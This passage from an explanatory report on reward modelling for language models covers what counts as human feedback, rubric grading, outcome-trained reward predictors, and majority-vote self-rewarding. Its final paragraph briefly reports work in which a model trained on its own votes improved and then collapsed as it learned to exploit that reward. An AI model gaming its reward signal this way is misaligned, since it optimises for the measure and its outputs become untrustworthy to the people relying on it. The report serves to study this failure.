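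| L4 | Rewards, tasks and policy develop together | An idealised loop in which people set goals and safety limits and carry out audits |

Recursive reward modelling, critique, debate and hindsight feedback all count as reward modelling from human feedback as long as developers fit the reward to people's verdicts. Rubrics are a borderline case. They express human standards, but people don't have to judge individual outputs, and the grader may be an existing language model instead of one fitted to judges' choices.

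A reward based only on measured outcomes is not human feedback, even if developers fit a model to predict it. Wen, Si and colleagues trained a system to predict research results that could serve as a reward model, but it learned from benchmark scores rather than human feedback. On a small test, it beat the experts' majority vote by about 15 percentage points, which is evidence that learned scores can exceed human judgement when the training data contains more than human judgement.

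At higher levels, humans do less of the work, which can make the reward less reliable. One method at L2 has a model answer a question many times and rewards the most common answer. If 40% of the answers are correct and 45% share the same mistake, the method rewards the mistake, and training makes it more common. Yang and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training improved a model at first, then made it collapse as it learned to exploit its own votes.
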